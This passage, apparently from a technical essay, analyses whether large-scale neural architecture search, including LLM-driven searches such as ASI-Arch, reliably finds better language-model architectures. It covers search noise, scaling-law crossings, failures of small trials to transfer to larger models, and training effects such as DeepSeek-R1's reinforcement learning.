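Part of the 0.23-point spread is noise. When Yang, Esperança and Carlucci retrained 32 networks, only about 74% of pairs stayed in the same order, a Kendall's tau of 0.48. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.13 points, which implies noise of about 0.12 points and a true spread of about 0.20. By the formula for noisy scores, going from a thousand random trials to a million would raise the winner's true accuracy by about 0.28 points. This estimate is probably too high because the upper tail of accuracies is short. Switching to the better training recipe gains more than ten times as much.

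### Limits of the random baselines

A random cell from the DARTS space performs well because people have already removed most of the ways to build a bad network, so these results don't show that search is useless in general. In the much wider space that So and colleagues used for Primer, most random programs failed, so picking at random would hardly have worked. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci call for search spaces that can produce both good and bad designs, and warn that narrow ones can't lead to truly innovative solutions.

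Yang, Esperança and Carlucci also left out the most compute-intensive methods by including only searches that took less than four GPU-days. In Real and colleagues' much larger test, evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search. For most of the eight fast methods, Yang and colleagues reused settings tuned for CIFAR-10 on the other four collections, so poor results there may reflect bad settings more than bad search methods.

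Given these studies, a record-breaking network from an automated search is evidence that the search found something special only if random networks from the same space, trained the same way, do clearly worse.

### A search that stopped improving

LESS, a method Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is an example of both diminishing returns and noisy selection. It briefly trains a supernet, then proposes 12 new cells in each round. Before scoring a cell, it trains a copy of the supernet for six more steps that include the cell. It uses the scores to guide the next proposals and finally returns the cell with the best record across all rounds. On NAS-Bench-201, a standard 60-round search takes about seven minutes on one GPU.

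Gandhi and colleagues extended eight searches to 120 rounds and looked up the true accuracy of the cells each search would have returned at different points. The accuracies below are averages on validation images.

| Rounds | Accuracy of the returned cell | New cells tried in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89.976% | 95.5 |
| 60 | 90.041% | 37.4 |
| 90 | 90.203% | 12.8 |
| 120 | 90.183% | 7.9 |

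The slight fall at the end is well within the margin of error. Doubling the search from 60 rounds to 120 improved the result in three of the eight runs, left it unchanged in four and made it worse in one. By the end, the searches had tried an average of only about 154 of the 15,625 possible cells, because their proposals had narrowed to variations on a few designs. The plateau is therefore partly due to the search method, and a method that explored more widely might have continued to improve.

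A wider search can find better networks but fail to select them. Gandhi and colleagues replaced the guided proposals with uniformly random ones and ran the search for 60 rounds again. The random version tried about 705 different cells instead of 133, and the best cell it tried scored 91.39%, compared with 90.66% for the guided version. But the cell it returned scored 89.01%, compared with 90.04%.

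Repeated measurement may explain some of this. The guided search scored each cell in about six rounds on average, while the random search usually scored a cell only once. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the random search's results down to the same number of cells as the guided search's, its choices were still worse, so the larger number of candidates was probably not the cause. They caution that this test did not equalise the number of measurements per cell. The random search's scores still correlated better with true accuracy overall, at 0.72 against 0.52, because its collection included many poor cells that were easy to rank low.

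Another of their experiments compares running more trials with better scoring. Without the six extra training steps, a 60-round search returned cells with an average accuracy of 89.33%. Tripling the rounds raised this to 89.40%. Keeping 60 rounds and adding the training steps raised it to 90.04%, in less time than the tripled search. With only eight runs of each, the gap between 89.40% and 90.04% could be due to chance.

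LESS performed worse in the larger DARTS space. Its three searches on CIFAR-10 produced networks that averaged 96.95% accuracy, slightly below the 97.03% average of Yang, Esperança and Carlucci's random networks. The two groups used different training code, so the comparison is rough.

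## Whether small trials show which large model will reason better

GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A million trials of that size would take 2 × 10^31 FLOP, or about 400 years on Colossus 2 at peak speed. A machine a thousand times faster would need about five months, but by then the models worth building would probably be much larger. Brute-force search is therefore feasible only with small models, and its results are useful only if the performance of small models predicts that of large ones. A proxy that ranks candidates well at one size can still rank them poorly at another.

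### How two scaling laws cross

For many architectures, the loss falls with training compute along a curve of roughly this form:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, a sets the height of the curve, and k sets how quickly it falls. If two architectures share the same E and k, the one with the smaller a is better at every size, which is roughly how Primer compared with the Transformer. If only E is the same, the curves of architectures A and B cross at

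C* = (a_B / a_A)^(1 / (k_B − k_A))

As an invented example, suppose A and B both have E = 1.7, and measure C in units of 10^18 FLOP. A has a = 1.8 and k = 0.10, and B has a = 1.9 and k = 0.11.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.500 | 3.600 |
| 10^19 | 3.130 | 3.175 |
| 10^20 | 2.836 | 2.845 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2.035 | 1.999 |

The curves cross at about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A search that ran its trials at any of the first three sizes would pick A, but at GPT-4's scale A would need about three times as much compute as B to reach the same loss. A's lead shrinks from 0.100 to 0.045 to 0.009 over those three sizes, a sign that B might overtake it, but a search that tests every candidate at one size can't detect this trend.

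### Changes that didn't carry over

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues implemented more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and trained the resulting models with the same settings. The standard model had 223 million weights, and nearly every variant matched it in either number of weights or amount of arithmetic.

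Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as replacing ReLU with another activation function, or they added weights or slowed the model. Several other helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, found by searching 15,000 candidates, ended with a loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the standard model's 1.838. It did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but much worse at summarising articles.

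To check that they had built the variants correctly, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was right. They also tested whether the variants needed different training settings by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182 after the same amount of training. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code and task where their inventors first tested them. A search that runs every trial in one codebase would have the same problem.

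That comparison used one model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models, covering ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. Their results for the Evolved Transformer come close to a real crossing.

| Size | Transformer, loss | Evolved Transformer, loss | Transformer, SuperGLUE | Evolved Transformer, SuperGLUE |
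|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The evidence for this crossing is imperfect. The tiny Evolved Transformer had about a fifth more weights than the tiny Transformer, which could explain its slight lead. Even at that size, it scored four points lower on a reading-comprehension test. At the largest size, it had fewer weights than the Transformer but needed more arithmetic. Still, the trend agrees with So and colleagues' 2019 finding that their design's advantage shrank as the models grew.

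Of the ten architectures, the standard Transformer improved fastest with compute, although others were better at particular sizes. Performer, which uses linear attention (layers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text), hardly improved between the base and large sizes. Tay and colleagues trained everything with settings close to those of T5, which Google had developed for a Transformer, so the comparison may favour the Transformer. Faster improvement also doesn't guarantee that one architecture will overtake another within the range of sizes that matters. A variant with a different output layer improved more slowly than the Transformer by the study's measure but had a lower loss at all five sizes, though its largest version needed about 75% more arithmetic.

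### A repeat with larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 changes, nearly all of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. They judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests instead of its loss. To measure noise, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random numbers and found that its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

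Six changes appeared to help. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce at least one false success about 62% of the time. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train with 3 billion weights, a problem the smaller trials hadn't revealed. Zhao and colleagues tried three times with different random numbers, and each run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

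The results at 3 billion weights also offer some encouragement for small trials. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline in the smaller models did so again, and two that had done serious harm were still harmful. But the seven ranked differently. Softpick, the best change at the smaller size, came sixth at the larger one, and a combination that had been indistinguishable from the baseline came first. With only seven changes and one run of each, the new order could be due to chance. All seven were also compared with the same single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, all of them would look better than they are.

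Primer's squared ReLU, one of the seven, added 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, too little to remain significant after the correction, and 0.9 points at 3 billion. This result from a 2021 search has therefore probably held up in a different codebase, though the gain is small.

Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each change, and some of their versions differed from the original designs. HyperConnections, a scheme for linking layers, made their 1.2-billion-weight model worse and their 3-billion-weight model unstable. They attribute a favourable report on HyperConnections to tests in a far larger model, with a fuller version than their code could support. Small trials alone can't show whether the scheme only helps in large models or whether they tested a weaker version of it.

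### Progress that depends on scale

The largest known improvement in language-model architecture was the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer, and its history is a useful test of what small trials would have shown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the improvement as a function f(C), where a Transformer needs only C / f(C) compute to perform as well as an LSTM that uses compute C. If f is constant, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

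One experiment compared LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two architectures therefore appear to have different values of k, and the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Most later changes to the Transformer behaved differently, with benefits that varied little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a version without the newer activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, and its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as a modern Transformer's. Small trials should therefore be a reasonable guide to changes like these, but most of them saved less than half the compute on their own. Combining the improvements the researchers tested, including the move from the LSTM, gave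 a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying their separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. If a search finds several improvements, their combined saving will probably also be smaller than the product of their separate savings.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer contributed a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7-fold, which also depends on scale. Because savings multiply, their shares of the total are usually calculated from their logarithms. By this measure, the two changes make up 88% of the total, with the Transformer alone making up 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had credited the Transformer with a sevenfold saving, or about 20% of the gains it estimated, but acknowledged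 that this might be too low if the architecture also made it easier to use more compute.

The figure of 352 depends on extrapolating from very small models across several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in k by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

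A search based on small trials would have chosen the Transformer, which was already ahead at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues trained. But the improvement would have looked like between about 8-fold and 29-fold, well below the estimated 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs do worse than others when small but better when large. They have no example, but a search that discards the losers of small trials would miss any such design.

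If the most valuable designs stand out only at scale, a laboratory with faster hardware should use much of the extra compute for larger trials. The number of candidates it could test would then grow by much less than a thousandfold.

### Comparing curves

A partial remedy is to test each candidate at several sizes and compare the fitted curves. ASI-Arch, the search run by language models, retested some of its designs in larger models. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard procedure for such tests, with a public record of successful and failed designs.

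The procedure trains a new architecture at five compute budgets: 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. It uses the same training text as a baseline and fits a curve of the form above to the final losses. Researchers can choose among three versions:

- The least expensive version trains one model per budget. It copies the baseline's best model size, amount of text, learning rate (the size of the training steps) and batch size.
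- A more thorough version trains four to six model sizes at each budget, in case the new design works best at a different size.
- The most thorough version also searches for the best learning rate and batch size. With the suggested grid, it would try 16 combinations for every model.

One run per budget adds up to

(1 + 3 + 10 + 30 + 100) × 10^18 = 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP

The compute that trained GPT-4 would therefore be enough for about 139,000 such tests, over five times the number of candidates in Primer's search. The middle version would allow between 23,000 and 35,000, and the full version about 1,500 to 2,200 if no parts of training runs were reused. A search for unfamiliar designs needs one of the more thorough versions, because settings that suit the baseline may not suit a very different network.

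Wang and colleagues fitted curves to two baselines, based on the architectures of the language models Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. They then trained four larger models, with up to about ten times the highest compute budget used in the fit, and compared the results with the predictions. The predictions were off by 0.32% on average and 0.49% at most, which is accurate enough to separate the two baselines. At 10^20 FLOP, the Qwen3.5 design had a loss of 2.713 and the OLMo 3 design 2.747, a gap that would take nearly 30% more compute to close.

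But GPT-4 used 200,000 times the highest budget, and Wang and colleagues have checked the predictions over only a factor of ten. Those checks also used curves fitted to many runs at each budget, so they don't show that the version that uses the least compute would predict as well. That version fits three unknowns (E, a and k) to only five points. If each measured loss were off by about 0.3%, the fitted k would be uncertain by roughly 0.02. The designs in the invented example differ in k by half that, so the procedure could easily miss their crossing. With a thousand times more compute, a laboratory could test the same number of candidates with a top budget of 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4 used only 200 times that.

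Wang and colleagues judge designs by more than loss. Promising designs go on to a second phase, which trains a model with about a billion weights on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long documents. This phase takes about 1.47 × 10^21 FLOP, ten times as much as the least compute-intensive first phase. If every candidate went through both phases, GPT-4's compute would cover only about 12,400 tests.

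### Why small models fail reasoning tests

A search for the network that reasons best should measure reasoning, but small models do so badly on reasoning tests that their scores barely distinguish one architecture from another. This is partly because many problems require several correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with independent probability p, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n.

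Suppose a better architecture raises p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.5 to 0.6. The success rate on ten-step problems then rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, a difference that is easy to mistake for luck. In a larger model, a smaller improvement in p, from 0.90 to 0.95, would raise the success rate from 35% to 60%.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that a score near chance (25% with four options) can hide what a model has learned. After 150 billion tokens, the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 models that Wang and colleagues trained scored 27.0% and 25.2% on a group of science and medical tests. The Qwen3.5 model also scored 25.6 on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but 77.6 when it had to write out its answers. It could evidently find answers in a text but not handle the multiple-choice format. After the extra 10 billion tokens, it scored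 84.3 on the multiple-choice version.

The extra training also improved the scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, far more than the choice of architecture did.

| GSM8K score | Qwen3.5 design | OLMo 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| After 150 billion tokens | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| After 10 billion more | 32.0 | 29.1 |

A search that compared designs after the first stage would have chosen between scores of 5.3 and 3.1. Even the later gap of 2.9 points isn't a fair measure of the architectures, because the OLMo 3 model used about 16% less compute and training settings tuned for the other design.

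Loss is easier to measure in small models, and it often tracks ability. Across Narang and colleagues' variants, the rank correlation between perplexity and test performance was 0.87 for language understanding but 0.69 for answering factual questions. Loss can be a poor guide to ability when a change affects how the network combines information from different words. Zhao and colleagues tested a form of attention that scores each word separately, instead of making the scores add up to a fixed total. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average test accuracy was 16 points lower. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the largest MLP-Mixer, which has no attention in the part that reads the input, had the same loss as the large Transformer, 1.61. But it scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE, while the Transformer scored 78.3. A brute-force search tries unusual designs like these, so it would probably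 meet such cases often.

### Tests built for small models

Researchers can also give small models artificial tasks that isolate one ability and are simple enough for them to learn. In a recall task, for example, the network receives a list of paired symbols and must then produce the partner of one of them. Researchers can lengthen the list until the network fails, and compare the lengths that different architectures can handle. The training text contains only the task, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model happened to learn the right facts or test format.

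Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, assembled a set of such tasks, including recall, copying selected symbols, compression and memorisation. They used small networks' scores on these tasks to design new combinations of attention and other layers. To test whether the scores predicted how well larger models would do, they then trained over 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Architectures that did better on the artificial tasks tended to have lower perplexity as language models, and some of the new combinations beat a well-tuned Transformer. This is good evidence that small artificial tasks can guide a search. But the study only showed that they predict perplexity, and recall and copying are at most parts of reasoning.

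Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's tasks are closer to reasoning. In one task from Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the network receives a shuffled set of links, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", and must work out where a chain ends after a certain number of links, without writing down the intermediate steps. In another, it must work out everything that a given item depends on in a branching structure.

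These tests led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which add a weighted mixture of the numbers representing the previous few words to the numbers representing each word. They need little extra computation and roughly doubled the number of links a Transformer could follow. They also helped several other architectures. Primer's search made a similar change to attention in 2021. Because two very different methods produced related designs, the improvement is more likely to be real.

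The evidence for transfer to ordinary language models is weaker. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text and found some of the same patterns, such as Canon layers bringing weak architectures up to the level of stronger ones. But differences in ordinary test scores at this size are often within the noise, which is why he used artificial tasks. The noise also makes it hard to confirm with such models that the artificial tasks predict reasoning. Relying on the artificial tasks for a search with millions of trials is also risky, because the search would find whatever network is best at following links, whether or not it is good at anything else.

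### The same architecture with different training

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is strong evidence that training can matter at least as much as architecture to how well a network reasons. DeepSeek made it by training an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, further with reinforcement learning, without changing the architecture. The brute-force argument depends on the assumption that architecture determines how well a network reasons.

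For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, including the working. A program checks the final answers against the correct one and gives each solution a reward r_i. It then calculates

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and adjusts the weights to make solutions with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Zoph and Le's controller learned in a similar way, but it was learning to choose architectures, whereas DeepSeek applied the idea to the weights of a single model.

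During the extra training, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students. This version, R1-Zero, was given no human-written examples of reasoning in that training. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and go back when something was wrong.

Two models with the same architecture can score very differently depending on how they were trained. A smaller model, with 32 billion weights, scored 47.0% on the same competition after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training to imitate R1's written solutions.

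A test of DeepSeek-V3-Base before the extra training would have missed most of what it could do. If architectures differ in how much they gain from reinforcement learning, a search would have to include that training in every trial, so each trial would take more computation. The search also couldn't use very small models, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already finds some correct solutions to reward.

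DeepSeek kept the architecture fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that architecture is unimportant. Architecture also helped make the result affordable. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it stores a compressed record of earlier text, which saves memory when solutions run to thousands of words. A design that halves the cost of each word allows twice as much practice, or solutions twice as long, for the same money.

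### Recursive designs

The best argument that architecture matters comes from networks that pass a problem through the same layers many times. An ordinary Transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each word, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing the next word. R1 gets around this limit by writing out its working and reading it back, while a recursive network repeats its layers internally without writing anything out.

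In 2025, the start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million weights. It contains two linked modules, one updating slowly and the other quickly, a design inspired by ideas about the brain. The company trained it on about a thousand examples per type of puzzle, plus altered copies. The model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini scored 34.5%. Sapient's model also solved 55% of a collection of very hard sudokus, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

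ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps private, and then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones were responsible. It reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025):

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five points, without any tuning of the Transformer.
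- The outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back in for refinement, mattered much more. Going from no refinement to a single round added 13 points.
- Most of the ability came from training on the example pairs of the same puzzles the network would later have to solve. When ARC Prize trained it on those alone, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set.

The part that gave the model its name therefore contributed little. But the loop is also part of how the network's operations connect, so these results don't show that only training matters. An architecture search could have found the loop if its search space allowed a network to feed its output back into itself and its training program corrected the answer after every round.

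Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights. She also tested a version that replaced attention with a fixed pattern of connections between grid positions.

| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny model with attention | Tiny model without attention |
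|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard sudokus | 55.0% | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

The arrangement clearly does matter here. Removing attention raised the sudoku score by almost 13 points but made the network useless on mazes. A search that scored candidates only on sudokus would have chosen the wrong design for every other test in the table.

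Each of these networks learns one family of puzzles and can't hold a conversation or write a program, so its scores are not directly comparable with a general language model's. The closest test on language, which used the Universal Transformer, was less favourable. That design also applies the same layers repeatedly, and Narang and colleagues couldn't bring it up to the standard Transformer's level in 25 attempts. The most helpful settings reduced the repetitions from 16 to 2. Language modelling depends on stored knowledge, which requires many weights, whereas a sudoku mainly requires many steps.

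It is also unclear how the recursive designs would perform at larger sizes. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers from two to four, accuracy on sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, which she attributed to overfitting on the small training set. With far more training data, the larger network might have been more accurate than the smaller one, but testing this would have required a much bigger trial.

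## Language models that propose and test architectures

People designed the recursive networks from ideas about how reasoning might work. Most automated searches used no such ideas. They combined operations from a list and learned only from the scores. A large language model has learned from much of the published research on network design, and it can write a new architecture as a program instead of choosing from a list. Researchers have used language models this way since at least 2023, and by 2025 a single search could train more than a thousand designs.

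### Architectures written as code

In the general method, a language model receives a program and its test results, then edits the program. A computer runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become starting points for later edits. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this method to any problem whose answers a computer can score. It runs candidates through a series of tests and discards weak ones early.

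AutoML-Zero and Primer also searched over programs, but they changed instructions at random. A language model's changes usually come with a stated reason, although many of its programs still fail. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a search called Genesys that writes each design one piece at a time and checks every piece. This raised the share of valid designs by about 86 percentage points over generating the whole program at once, which means that at most about 14% of the programs generated at once were valid.

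People still decide what these searches may change. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, the best-known search of this kind. The researchers instructed the language model to rewrite one type of layer, keep the layer's inputs, outputs and main dimensions, and avoid computation that grows with the square of the text length. The last rule excludes standard attention, so ASI-Arch could not have rediscovered the Transformer.

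### How ASI-Arch works

The search starts from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. DeltaNet stores what it has read in a matrix S of fixed size, which it updates after every token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t × (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) × k_tᵀ

Here k_t is a key, v_t is the value to store under that key, and β_t sets the strength of the update. S_{t−1}k_t is what the memory currently returns for the key, so each update corrects part of the memory's error. Gated DeltaNet, a later version, can also let old contents fade.

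Each trial has five steps:

1. A language model receives one parent design from the ten best so far and four other designs from the next forty. It writes a reason for a change and the code for it in one pass, which keeps the code from drifting away from the plan.
2. Automatic checks compare the reason with earlier ones and reject near-copies. They also look for faulty code, excessive computation and leaks that would let the network see the words it has to predict.
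3. The program trains a network with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging model reads the error message and attempts a repair. The program stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or has a suspiciously low loss.
4. Another language model compares the results with those of the parent and of closely related designs, and writes down which changes seem to have helped.
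5. The program stores the results and the analysis. For the next proposal, it also retrieves the three most relevant of about 150 notes, which summarise about 100 papers on linear attention.

The score that decides which designs become parents is

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

where Δ_loss and Δ_benchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and test accuracy, and σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements. J is a language model's rating of the design, between 0 and 1, for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. A third of the score is therefore an opinion.

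Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of every component. It attributed 51.7% to notes on existing research, 38.2% to the analysis of earlier trials and 10.1% to original invention. In the most successful designs, only 6.6% of components were classed as original. These designs relied mainly on gates and convolutions and rarely used exotic components such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

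### From 1,773 candidates to five

| Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | all beat DeltaNet on average |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for the 1,773 small trials. By the usual formula, those trials needed about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a chip performing 10^15 operations per second would finish in about 60 hours. Small networks leave most of a large chip idle, and testing and failed runs probably account for some of the extra time. So a chip with a thousand times the peak speed would not have run a thousand times as many of these trials unless researchers had also found a way to keep it busy.

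The first threshold was low, since 76% of candidates passed it. If their scores followed a bell curve, it was 0.7 standard deviations below their average. Gated DeltaNet had already improved on DeltaNet, and the language model could draw on ideas like gating from the literature notes. But at 340 million weights, the 105 designs also beat Gated DeltaNet, by 0.27 to 2.48 points on an average of seven tests. The comparison included no standard Transformer, so "state of the art" here means better than other linear-time designs trained in the same way.

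The small trials did little to rank these survivors. The ten with the highest test scores at 20 million weights averaged 43.45 at 340 million, while the nine with the lowest averaged about 43.4. The highest scorer at 340 million weights, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had led Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points in the small trials, where the top design led it by 4.09. One reason is that the small trials used only 500 questions per test. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the sampling error on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or roughly 2 points for one of these tests and 0.8 points for an average of seven. The error in comparing two models is smaller if both answer the same questions, but a lead of 0.43 points is still weak evidence. The table also includes only designs that had passed every stage, so it can't show how well the small trials weeded out bad ones.

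### How large the gains are

These are the results for models with 1.3 billion weights. The search used the development tests to choose designs but did not use the six new tests.

| Design | Development tests | New tests | Overall | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
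| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues describe this gain as nearly three times the 0.34 points gained by Mamba2, which they call the strongest human-designed competitor. FusionGatedFIRNet sends information along several parallel paths, some for nearby words and some for distant ones, and gives each path its own gate so that the paths don't compete.

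That ratio is unreliable because 0.34 points is a very small difference. The scores on QA4MRE, one of the new tests, suggest that it has 120 questions. If so, six more correct answers would raise the overall average by 0.36 points. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, although it had been ahead at 340 million weights. Most of that gap comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower. Without BoolQ, the two are 0.12 points apart.

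The 0.97-point gain is harder to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs of a 1.2-billion-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.28. The gain is more than three times that, though the tests were different and choosing the best of five results favours lucky runs. The new designs also did better on perplexity, which is usually a steadier measure. All five beat DeltaNet on the Wikipedia text, and FusionGatedFIRNet beat Mamba2 by a clear margin.

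The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the development tests but only 0.29 on the new ones. Choosing designs by their development scores probably explains part of this difference. However, Mamba2, which ASI-Arch had no part in choosing, gained 0.71 points on the development tests and lost 0.13 on the new ones. The new tests may be less sensitive to this kind of improvement.

The five discovered designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet, processing between 3,426 and 4,168 tokens per second, compared with DeltaNet's 5,063 on the same hardware. In the time they took to train, DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text, which might have reduced their lead. They needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet.

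Xu and colleagues also had the system turn the patterns in its best designs into rules and apply them to three other linear-time architectures. In models with 340 million weights, the rules raised Mamba2's score by 0.35 points, HGRN2's by 0.14 and GLA's by 2.05. GLA had been the weakest of the three, and its new score of 47.60 was still slightly below those of the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2.

### Whether discoveries grow with compute

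Xu and colleagues plot the running total of the 105 designs against the number of trials. The line is nearly straight, and they conclude that "breakthroughs grow steadily with compute".

A blind search would produce a straight line too. Here, 105 of 1,773 trials, or about one in 17, produced a design better than Gated DeltaNet. At that rate, a thousand times as many trials would yield 105,000 such designs, but the brute-force argument depends on the best one, which might be only slightly better than the best of the 105.

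The total also depends on how many designs Xu and colleagues chose to retest. About 70% of the 150 they retested passed at 340 million weights, but they did not retest around 1,200 others that had passed the small trials. If those had passed at half that rate, the total would have been about 525.

The average fitness of the top 50 designs rose sharply over the first 400 trials and began to flatten around the 900th. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the S-shaped function, which turns equal improvements into smaller and smaller changes in fitness. They point out that the top 50 continued to improve in loss and test accuracy.

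The explanation is mathematically sound, but continued improvement in the top 50 doesn't show that the search was learning. Fifty designs are an eighth of 400 but only 3% of 1,773, so the average of the top 50 would rise even in a blind search. If scores followed a bell curve, that average would rise from 1.65 to 2.29 standard deviations above the mean as the number of designs grew from 400 to 1,773. Flattening the measured improvements also gives the language model's rating more influence later in the search. Xu and colleagues cite the steady rise of this rating as evidence of progress, but the search was using the rating to select designs.

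About 78% of the successful designs found after the 900th trial had parents from the first 900 trials. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that the search reused its best early designs instead of repeatedly refining a single one. It also means that most later successes did not build directly on other late ones, so there is little sign that gains accumulated from one discovery to the next.

Two shorter runs that Xu and colleagues carried out later, with 120 results each, show how the best score changed. (The scores are out of 3 and include the language model's rating.)

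| Results so far | Notes chosen by people | Notes chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 40 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 60 | 2.352 | 2.451 |
| 80 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
| 100 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
| 120 | 2.516 | 2.550 |

A blind search would set an average of about 1.8 new records between its 20th and 120th results. The table shows at least one new record in the first run and at least two in the second. Two short runs are too few to be conclusive, but their results look much more like the occasional records of a blind search than like steady growth.

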